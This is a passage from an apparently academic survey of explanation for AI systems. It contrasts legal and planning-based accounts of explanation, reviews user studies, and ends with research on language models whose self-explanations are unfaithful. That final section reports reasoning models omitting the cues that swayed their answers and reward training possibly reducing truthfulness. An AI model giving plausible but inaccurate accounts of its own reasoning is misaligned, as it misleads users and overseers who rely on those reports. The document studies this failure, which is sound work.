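They add that a restriction on a plan, such as leaving out a certain action, can count as a change to i. A planner's input is the whole planning problem, including the available actions, so Fox and colleagues were also changing an input. But they changed what the planner was allowed to do, whereas an investigator who edits Ana's savings changes a fact about Ana.

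### Whether to define explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues start by defining an explanation as a description of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion. Fox and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear way to define what constitutes a good explanation". Strictly speaking, both can be right, because a description can meet the definition and still be a bad explanation.

Fox and colleagues can include more questions because they work without a definition. In another of their examples, a user asks whether the planner would find a significantly better plan with 10 more minutes. A mission controller could well need to know this, but the answer falls outside the legal definition because it predicts the planner's performance and doesn't describe how the planner reached a conclusion.

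The legal group needed a definition more than Fox and colleagues did. Fox and colleagues come closest to a general standard when they advise that explanations should avoid the obvious, but a regulator can't do much with that advice.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose an autonomous car suddenly veers off an empty road. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give this as an example of an output that is suspicious in itself. If the manufacturer has kept the sensor data, an investigator can replay it with changes and see which changes keep the car on the road. She can do this without seeing the software, but she has to translate the sensor readings into terms such as shadows and lane markings.

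To follow Fox and colleagues' procedure, she would make the car drive straight on and then plan the rest of the journey. She would need a model of the road and of what each action does, and a planner that can use it, but she could then compare the safety of the two journeys.

A planning model already uses such terms, so little translation is needed. But the comparison is only as accurate as the model. If the model wrongly represents the road ahead as clear, driving straight on will look safer than it was. Replaying the sensor data doesn't carry this risk, because it tests only what the car would have done.

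### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Explaining a choice means saying what led to it, while justifying it means showing that it was a good one. A lender that refuses a man a loan because of his race can fully explain the refusal without justifying it, and a court may need that explanation.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test is for explanation in this sense. A rule passes the test if it predicts what the system does in nearby cases, whether or not the system's decisions are good.

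Fox and colleagues' comparison of plans is closer to justification. Their answer about the rock sample was that not using Rover0 leads to a worse plan. This would be true even if someone had picked the original plan at random. It explains the planner's choice only if the planner was searching for short plans and would have chosen differently if the other plan had been shorter.

Varying the inputs can help settle this. Suppose Rover0 now needs 100 time units to sample the rock while Rover1 still needs 8, so using Rover1 would be much faster. If the planner switches to Rover1, speed probably did matter to its original choice. If it still selects Rover0, the comparison was true but was not the reason for the choice.

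The gap is widest for Fox and colleagues' question about why one plan is cheaper or safer than another. If a planner that ignored cost produces a cheaper plan than the user's, the lower cost is a good reason to carry the plan out, but it can't be why the planner chose it.

Neither group fully separates explanation from justification. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that an explanation of a decision generally means its "reasons or justifications". They do separate the two when they discuss statistical evidence. If an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, its record may justify using it without explaining any particular landing.

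Machine learning researchers also mix them up. In their survey, Gilpin and colleagues identify a group of explanations that admittedly do not represent how a system made its decision but offer some justification for it to build trust. They consider it unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits users can't understand. A comparison of two plans is less dangerous because the user can see both, but she may wrongly infer that the planner had considered and rejected her alternative.

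Justification is sometimes an adequate substitute for explanation. Someone who has to approve a plan before the rovers set off mainly needs to know whether there is a better one. How the planner produced it matters much less to her than it would to a court.

### What the asker already knows

Suppose the lender publishes its rule, and Ana has read it and knows her own figures. The lender then writes that it refused her because her savings were below $50,000 and her income was below $40,000. This is a good explanation by Doshi-Velez and colleagues' standard, but it fails Fox and colleagues' standard because it tells her nothing she didn't already know.

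Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider people's expectations only to decide when someone is owed an explanation. They observe that we often want one when we don't understand a decision or think it could have been better. The explanation must then cover the factors in the decision, regardless of what the person knew beforehand. This makes sense for legal purposes. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence is also giving them to the appeal court, and a company shouldn't be able to shorten its explanation by claiming that the applicant already knew most of it.

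The two groups also stop asking questions at different points. Once an investigator has shown that race played an improper role in a loan decision, the company can legally choose whether to find out if bad data or a bad algorithm was responsible. In the rover example, the user keeps asking until she learns something useful. This kind of exchange fits Gilpin and colleagues' suggestion that a why-question has been answered when the asker can no longer keep asking why.

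It is hard to automate explanations that account for what someone already knows. When Krarup and colleagues turned questions about plans into planning problems, they assumed that every user already knows the model and the plan. This assumption rules out empty answers, such as restating the goal, but it also treats newcomers and experts as if they lacked the same information.

### Questions that appear on only one list

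Only the legal list asks why similar cases got different decisions. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Tim Miller shows that this question differs in form from the usual one, which asks why one thing happened instead of an alternative. Let M be a causal model, u its inputs, φ what happened and ψ the contrast. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement, such as φ or ψ, is true given a model and its inputs.

> Why (M, u) ⊨ φ rather than ψ?
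>
> Why (M, u) ⊨ φ but (M′, u′) ⊨ ψ?

In a "rather than" question, the second event never happened, as in "Why did Rover0 take the sample rather than Rover1?" In a "but" question, both events happened, as in "Why did the lender refuse Ana but accept Ben?"

The "but" form also covers a case that neither list mentions explicitly. Suppose the lender refuses Ana in March, retrains its model, and accepts her in June with the same figures. Her inputs didn't change, so the explanation has to be about the original model, M, and the retrained model, M′.

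Only the planning list includes questions about failure and replanning. "Why can't you do that?" arises when a planner finds no plan, which can't happen with the lender's rule because it gives a decision about everyone. "Why do I need to replan now?" is a "but" question about time, equivalent to "Why did the plan work this morning but not now?"

### Swapping the examples

Suppose Ana asks why the lender didn't offer her a smaller loan. Varying the inputs shows that the rule doesn't use the loan amount, so the lender would have refused her a loan of any size. This is true, but it doesn't tell her what would be wrong with lending her less.

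To use Fox and colleagues' method, we have to add a model of what happens after the lender makes a loan, and a metric. Let the metric be expected profit. Suppose the lender charges 10% interest, loses half the money if a borrower defaults, and spends $300 on processing each loan. Suppose also that Ana has a 20% chance of defaulting on $20,000 but only a 10% chance of defaulting on $5,000. Then the lender can expect

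> $20,000 loan: 0.8 × $2,000 − 0.2 × $10,000 − $300 = −$700
>
> $5,000 loan: 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $2,500 − $300 = −$100

Refusing Ana earns the lender nothing, which is better than either alternative. Ana learns from this comparison that a small loan would lose money only because of the processing cost, so she could offer to pay a fee. If processing cost $100 instead, the small loan would earn $100 on average, and the comparison would show that refusing her was a mistake by the lender's own metric.

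This is a much better answer, but it justifies the refusal rather than explaining it, because the lender's system never calculated a profit. The figures could explain why the managers wrote the rule, provided the managers calculated them.

For the rovers, changing almost any input would have changed the plan. Slowing Rover1 down slightly, for example, would shift most of the schedule. Asking which input would have changed the plan is therefore useful only if the asker also says what sort of plan she has in mind.

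Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, work out this idea. Given a planning problem P and a property ψ that the user wants a plan to have, they look for the problem P′ that solves

> minimise Δ(P, P′), such that some valid plan for P′ has property ψ

where Δ counts the changes needed to turn P into P′. The user decides which kinds of change to allow. In one of their examples, a truck and its cargo are at a depot, but the driver is at a coffee shop and has no way to walk to the truck. No plan exists, and the smallest change that creates one is to start the driver at the depot. This comes close to answering "Why can't you do that?", which Fox and colleagues found so hard.

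It also gives the reason that Fox and colleagues had to look up themselves in the rover example. If the user asks why Rover0 didn't collect the soil, the smallest change that would let it do so is to give it a usable route to waypoint 2, assuming it carries the right equipment.

The method explains less when the alternative was already possible. If the user asks why Rover1 didn't take the rock sample, the smallest change is no change, because a plan in which Rover1 takes it already exists. Gigante and colleagues foresee such results, since a planner may have picked one of several valid plans, but they expect them to be unlikely in practice. In the rover example, the first question about an alternative leads to such a result. The reason for the planner's choice is the duration of the plans, but the definition Gigante and colleagues use ignores how good a plan is.

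| Question | Answer from changing the inputs | Answer from forcing the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse Ana? | Savings of $50,000 would have got her the loan | None without a model of what follows a loan |
| Why didn't it offer her a smaller loan? | The rule would refuse her any amount | A $5,000 loan would lose $100 on average |
| Why didn't Rover1 sample the rock? | It could have, with no change | The plan would take 10 units longer |
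| Why didn't Rover0 collect the soil? | It has no route to waypoint 2 | The planner finds no such plan |

At least for the rovers, the methods are complementary. Changing the inputs is informative when something made the alternative impossible, while comparing plans helps when the alternative was possible but worse.

Gigante and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is often no harder in the worst case than finding a plan. Their proofs cover only problems without durations or costs, so they do not strictly apply to the rovers.

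### Subject matter or explanation itself?

Some of these differences would disappear if both groups had studied the same system. Forcing an action is useful only if it affects what happens next, and questions about replanning arise only when a plan takes time to carry out. For example, if a lender reviewed credit limits every month, its customers would soon ask, "Why are you changing my limit now?"

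The question about similar cases matters whenever the output affects people who can compare themselves with one another, even when that output is a plan. If a planning program schedules hospital shifts and gives one nurse six night shifts and an equally qualified colleague two, the first nurse will want to know why. Fox and colleagues could leave the question out because their examples involve rovers and underwater vehicles, which have no claim to equal treatment.

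The differences over the asker's knowledge and over justification are about explanation itself, because they remain when both groups consider the same example. In the rover example, the answer "Rover0 took the sample so that it could transmit the data later" correctly describes Rover0's part in the plan, but Fox and colleagues call it naive because the user can already see this for herself. The legal definition does not rule out an answer for being obvious to the user. If a planner ignored cost but happened to produce a cheaper plan than the user's, Fox and colleagues would accept the lower cost as an answer to her question about cost. Under the legal definition, the lower cost would explain nothing, because cost played no part in how the planner reached its conclusion.

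### Could one list absorb the other?

The legal list can cover some planning questions that seem to fall outside it. A planning problem is an input and a plan is a conclusion, so "Why do I need to replan now?" becomes a question about which changed fact made a difference. For the underwater vehicle, the answer is the missing route. "Why do I not need to replan now?" becomes a question about a fact that changed without making a difference. But "Why is your plan cheaper than mine?" is hard to translate because it is about how two plans compare, not how an input affects either one.

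We could also treat the lender's decision as a plan with one action. The planning list would then cover "Why didn't you approve me?", at least if the lender has a metric. We would still need to add the question about similar cases and use a method like Gigante and colleagues' to find which facts would have changed the result.

A general notation makes a merged list easy to write down. Miller's two forms cover most of the questions on both lists, and so do the o's and i's that Čyras and colleagues use. Čyras and colleagues also include a question that is on neither 2017 list: what could someone change about the system itself so that it gives a better outcome for the same information? A regulator might ask this about Ana's lender, and one answer would be to lower the savings threshold to $10,000.

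But a shared notation doesn't determine which answers are acceptable. Čyras and colleagues decline to define their terms formally, partly because they expect any definition to be incomplete and controversial. A merged list would need to specify, for each question, whether the answer must predict what the system does or show that the system's choice was good, and whether it must tell the asker something new.

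## Tests of question-based explanation with users and models

Neither 2017 paper tested its questions on the people the answers were meant to help. Researchers who study how people use computers had already begun running such tests and had found that some kinds of answer help much more than others.

### The experiments of Lim and Dey

Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied context-aware applications, which act on what their sensors detect without waiting for a command. For example, a phone might silence itself during a meeting, and its owner may not know what it sensed or why it went quiet. For *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey described four applications to people and collected their questions. According to *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), the resulting types of question covered inputs, outputs, certainty, control and the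 system's reasoning, such as why, why not, how and what if.

Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami measured what the answers do for people in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. Explanations of the same four types for Ana's lender might look like this:

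| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | Your savings and income are both low |
| Why didn't you approve me? | Your savings are below $50,000, and you don't meet the income and arrears conditions |
| What if I had no arrears? | We would still refuse you |
| How could I get approved? | Save at least $50,000, or earn at least $40,000 and clear your arrears |

Answers to why-questions improved people's understanding and trust. People who received why-not answers understood less than those who received why answers, but still performed adequately. What-if and how-to answers helped less.

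This counts slightly against the view that people mainly want contrasts, since only the why-not answers name the contrast. But the researchers decided which explanations each participant saw, so the experiment compares the answers as teaching material. It doesn't show what happens when people get answers to questions they have actually asked.

In *Investigating Intelligibility for Uncertain Context-Aware Applications* (2011), Lim and Dey also tested explanations in one application that detected location and another that detected sounds. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application when its confidence was high, but worsened them when it behaved appropriately with low confidence.

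### A question bank for designers

Liao, Gruen and Miller wanted to know whether researchers' methods for explaining opaque models matched what users of commercial products ask. They worked out which questions each existing method could answer. They added two types of question to Lim and Dey's, "how to be that" (what would change the output) and "how to still be this" (what could change without affecting the output). Darwiche's smallest reversals answer the first, and his sufficient reasons answer the second. With three descriptive categories, there were nine categories of question in total.

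They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Each interviewee first listed questions that users ask, then went through cards showing the categories.

| Category | An applicant's version | What the interviewees reported |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the lender base its system on? | Users wanted to know about gaps and biases in the data |
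| Output | What does a refusal mean for my next application? | Users asked how to make use of the output |
| Performance | How often is the system wrong? | Repeatedly ranked at the bottom |
| How | How does it treat applicants in general? | Many users only wanted the top factors |
| Why, why not | Why did it refuse me and not accept me? | Often ranked at the top, and raised for every product |
| What if, how to be that, how to still be this | What would get me the loan? | Only three user questions in all the interviews |

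The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted a category and 46 did not. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the 46, such as a request for a summary of an article, because they did not generalise to other AI products. The other 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, why it uses a certain factor, what a term means and what happened to other users.

The bank covered 124 of 148 relevant questions, or 84%. This probably overstates its coverage, because the count includes questions that came up after the interviewees had seen the cards, which may have prompted some of them. All the interviewees worked for one company, and they were reporting users' questions rather than their own.

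A question can also fit a category that existing methods handle badly, and why-not questions were the main example. One interviewee worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME would list boot cut as the reason for a prediction that an item would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Another interviewee complained that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did not explain why the system had made an error. Liao and colleagues point out that the alternative a user has in mind is often not available to the model, and they recommend letting the user specify it.

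The low demand for counterfactuals is surprising, because both 2017 lists depend on asking what would have happened otherwise. But most of these products supported analysts and other professionals, who have less reason to ask what would have changed a result than someone a lender has turned down. Few commercial products offered such answers at the time, and people may not request something they have never seen.

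Some users wanted a justification instead. A designer of a clinical tool reported that doctors disliked hearing how the system reached its recommendation. They preferred to see the evidence a colleague would look for, such as a published study of patients like theirs.

### Experts' questions and society's questions

In *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019), Gilpin, Testart and colleagues argue that researchers have built explanations mostly for people like themselves. They call these *inside* explanations, which help experts debug and validate a system. *Outside* explanations would serve people without technical training, such as officials, insurers and accident victims. After a self-driving car crash, these people want to know why it happened and whether it could have been avoided.

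They sort the methods for explaining neural networks into three groups and list the questions each cannot answer. Methods that relate inputs to outputs can explain why an input led to an output, but not why those inputs mattered most. Methods that examine a network's internal representations can show what information it contains, but not why that information is relevant to the output or how the network learned it. Networks that generate their own explanations come closest to answering "Why did this output happen?", but the explanation may not accurately describe the model.

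In the table by Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, none of the groups can answer how the output could have been different. That seems too pessimistic even for 2019, because Wachter and colleagues had generated counterfactuals for neural networks two years earlier. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues also did not ask any members of the public what they wanted to know. Their argument is stronger for systems with many components, where a crash may result from an inconsistency between two parts that each worked as designed. Explaining either part alone would not reveal the inconsistency.

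### Do current algorithms answer only one question?

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a user whose spam filter has classified an email as spam. They argue that current explanation algorithms address only one of seven questions the user could reasonably ask.

| Alice's question | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | Not addressed: the answer lies in how engineers created the filter |
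| How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | Addressed |
| What distinguishes spam from other email in the training data? | Addressed only as a side effect of the question above |
| How does the filter work? | Not addressed: the answer includes how engineers trained it |
| Does it work like my old filter? | Trivial: two complex models almost never work alike |
| Why does it disagree with me? | Trivial for the same reason |
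| What is the difference between spam and normal email? | Not addressed: this is about the world, not the filter |

Writing out the whole filter would correctly answer the remaining question, but Alice could not use the answer. Renftle and colleagues therefore restate the question as how to represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes, which are attributes that people can understand and talk about, much like factors.

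Answering this involves *approximation*, which means finding a simpler function that behaves like the model, and *translation*, which means relating the quantities the model uses to terms people know. Suppose the filter relies on a single number computed from the text. That number may closely track the presence of the word "money", or it may track nothing that has a name, and someone has to investigate to find out. Researchers have worked more on approximation than on translation, and doing both at once is still an open problem.

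Ana's lender needs neither, because its rule is already a simple function of three factors. The rule is enough to answer her questions about what the system does, so the reduction works well for those questions.

Now suppose Ana asks for a justification for refusing someone who earns $30,000. Imagine two lenders with the same rule. Customers with low incomes and low savings often default at the first lender but repay as reliably as everyone else at the second.

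1. The two systems are the same function f.
2. Any simple representation of f is therefore equally accurate for both.
3. The first lender's record supports the refusal and the second's does not.
4. So no representation of f can tell Ana whether the refusal was justified.

The example supports Renftle and colleagues' warning against expecting too much of these algorithms. They criticise the common reasoning that an algorithm makes a model explainable, the explanation justifies the decision, and the justification produces trust. People can understand a model and still reject the justification, and they can trust a model they don't understand because of its past performance or its promoters' reputation.

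A program can help justify a decision if someone gives it information beyond the model. For example, someone could give it the default rates and profit metric used to calculate that a smaller loan to Ana would lose money.

The rest of the argument is open to several objections. Renftle and colleagues rule out Alice's first question by reading it as a question about how engineers built the filter. They also mention another reading, which is surely closer to what Alice means. On that reading, a counterfactual would answer her question, for instance by showing that the filter would have accepted the email with a few words changed. In a note, they count counterfactuals, along with feature attributions, as local approximations of the model. This lets them keep the claim that there is only one question, but it stretches "simple function" to cover a single fact about one altered email.

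They also deal with disagreement too quickly. If Alice asks why the filter's decision about an email differs from hers, she wants to know what in the email affected its decision but not hers. Telling her that complex models and people rarely work alike doesn't help.

Some algorithms address how a model came about. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues' examples include influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction depended on particular training examples. Influence functions would disprove a claim that all algorithms ignore a model's creation, but Renftle and colleagues write only that algorithms "so far tend to" ignore it.

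### Asking a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to produce text, and people can ask it anything they can put into words. Alice could ask a spam filter built on one all seven of her questions and would probably get a fluent answer to each, but the answers might not be true.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the problem with two equations:

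> Y = f(X, U_Y)
>
> Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

X is the prompt, Y is the model's decision, and Z is its explanation. U_Y and U_Z stand for hidden influences, such as the training data and random variation. The model produces Z from the prompt and the decision, but the equations don't ensure that Z includes what was in U_Y. Given Ana's file and the word "refused", a language model could write a convincing explanation even if a person had made the decision.

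An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable, whether or not it is faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) extends this distinction to models' reports about themselves, such as "I'm uncertain". Its experiments changed the wording of a situation while the model's functional state stayed fixed, and the reports changed with the wording.

Researchers can't directly observe a large model's true reasons, so they change the prompt and see how the model responds. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains that this seems generous. The experimenter then inserts the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes and leave it out otherwise.

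This is Doshi-Velez and colleagues' question about changing a factor, and it has the same weakness when a decision has several sufficient causes. Someone with Ana's income and savings would be refused with or without an overdue payment. An explanation that mentions the payment would therefore be classed as unfaithful, even though low savings and an overdue payment together are one of Ana's sufficient reasons.

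Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this type of test on *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They inserted cues into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. The other two reasoning models, based on Qwen-2.5 and Gemini 2, also did much better than every non-reasoning model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

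Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about those in use in late 2026. Even DeepSeek-R1, which had the better figure, failed to describe the influence in about four cases out of ten. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, often according to what people prefer, so training a model to please readers may make it less truthful with them.

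*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that a model must mention a hint to be faithful. A hint might, for example, lead a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and the chain of thought might report that argument accurately. The experiment recorded a model's answer to a question, added a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a different answer, and examined the cases in which the model switched answers. It covered three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, on three sets of questions.

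Whether the omission matters depends on the question. If someone asks how the model got from the argument to its answer, the chain of thought may be a good reply. But it does not explain why the model chose B when it would otherwise have chosen A, because it leaves out the professor's supposed opinion, which made the difference.

Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, describes earlier work on Claude models in which experimenters cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it. *Lie to Me* concludes from the literature that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. *RFEval* (2026) combines this kind of test with a check that the reasoning and the final answer are consistent,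 since a model can give a correct answer after reasoning that contradicts it.

How-to questions are easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The experimenters then gave each model its edited input and recorded the *flip rate*, the share of edits that changed the prediction. Larger models did better: the correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points, after allowing for differences between datasets, model families and prompts.

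This is the most encouraging of these results, though the trend has to flatten before it reaches 100%. The test also measures whether a model can predict behaviour, which is less than reporting a reason. A model could make a film review positive by replacing every sentence, and this would not show which sentence had mattered. The study therefore also measured how close the edits were to the original, and found that they stayed close in meaning. As with Ana's two counterfactuals, an edit that passes the test doesn't show that a different edit would also have worked.

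### Satisfaction and correctness

The larger models' edits in that study also overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important. This overlap is a good sign only if the models and the people rely on the same things. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues describe a breast cancer classifier that had learned to recognise the resolution of the scanner, because images from the high-resolution scanner more often showed cancer. If a program explained one of this classifier's predictions by pointing to a dense mass with irregular edges, the explanation would be false, but a radiologist would probably find it clear and sensible.

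Many user studies could not detect such a mistake. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on explanations and users, and cites a scheme that separates four things to measure: how good an explanation is, how satisfied people are with it, what they then believe about the system, and how well they perform with it. The study of plan comparisons by Krarup and colleagues, for example, measured satisfaction, which can be high even when an explanation gives people false beliefs.

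*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists criteria for judging explanations, including faithfulness, compactness, ease of understanding and coherence with what the person already knows. The false explanation of the cancer prediction does well on all of these except faithfulness. The true one does badly on coherence, because no radiologist expects a scanner's resolution to indicate cancer. An engineer who chose between them by averaging people's ratings might well pick the false one.

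Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test of faithfulness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers can find out what people have learned with a *simulatability test*, in which participants read explanations and then predict the model's output. The choice of cases is critical to what this test can detect. If all the test images came from the original hospital, a radiologist who believed the false explanation might predict the classifier's output quite well, because masses and high resolution would usually occur together. The test would reveal the mistake if it included images of healthy tissue from the high-resolution scanner.

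Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues which found that simplified tests of this kind, in which people predict a model's output, are poor predictors of success in real tasks. Someone who relies on a system for advice often needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, and a simulatability test does not measure that. Liao, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking participants to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, and checking their answers against how uncertain it really is. Doshi-Velez and Kim prefer a more expensive test, in which researchers give the explanations to the people who will use them and measure whether they do their actual work better.
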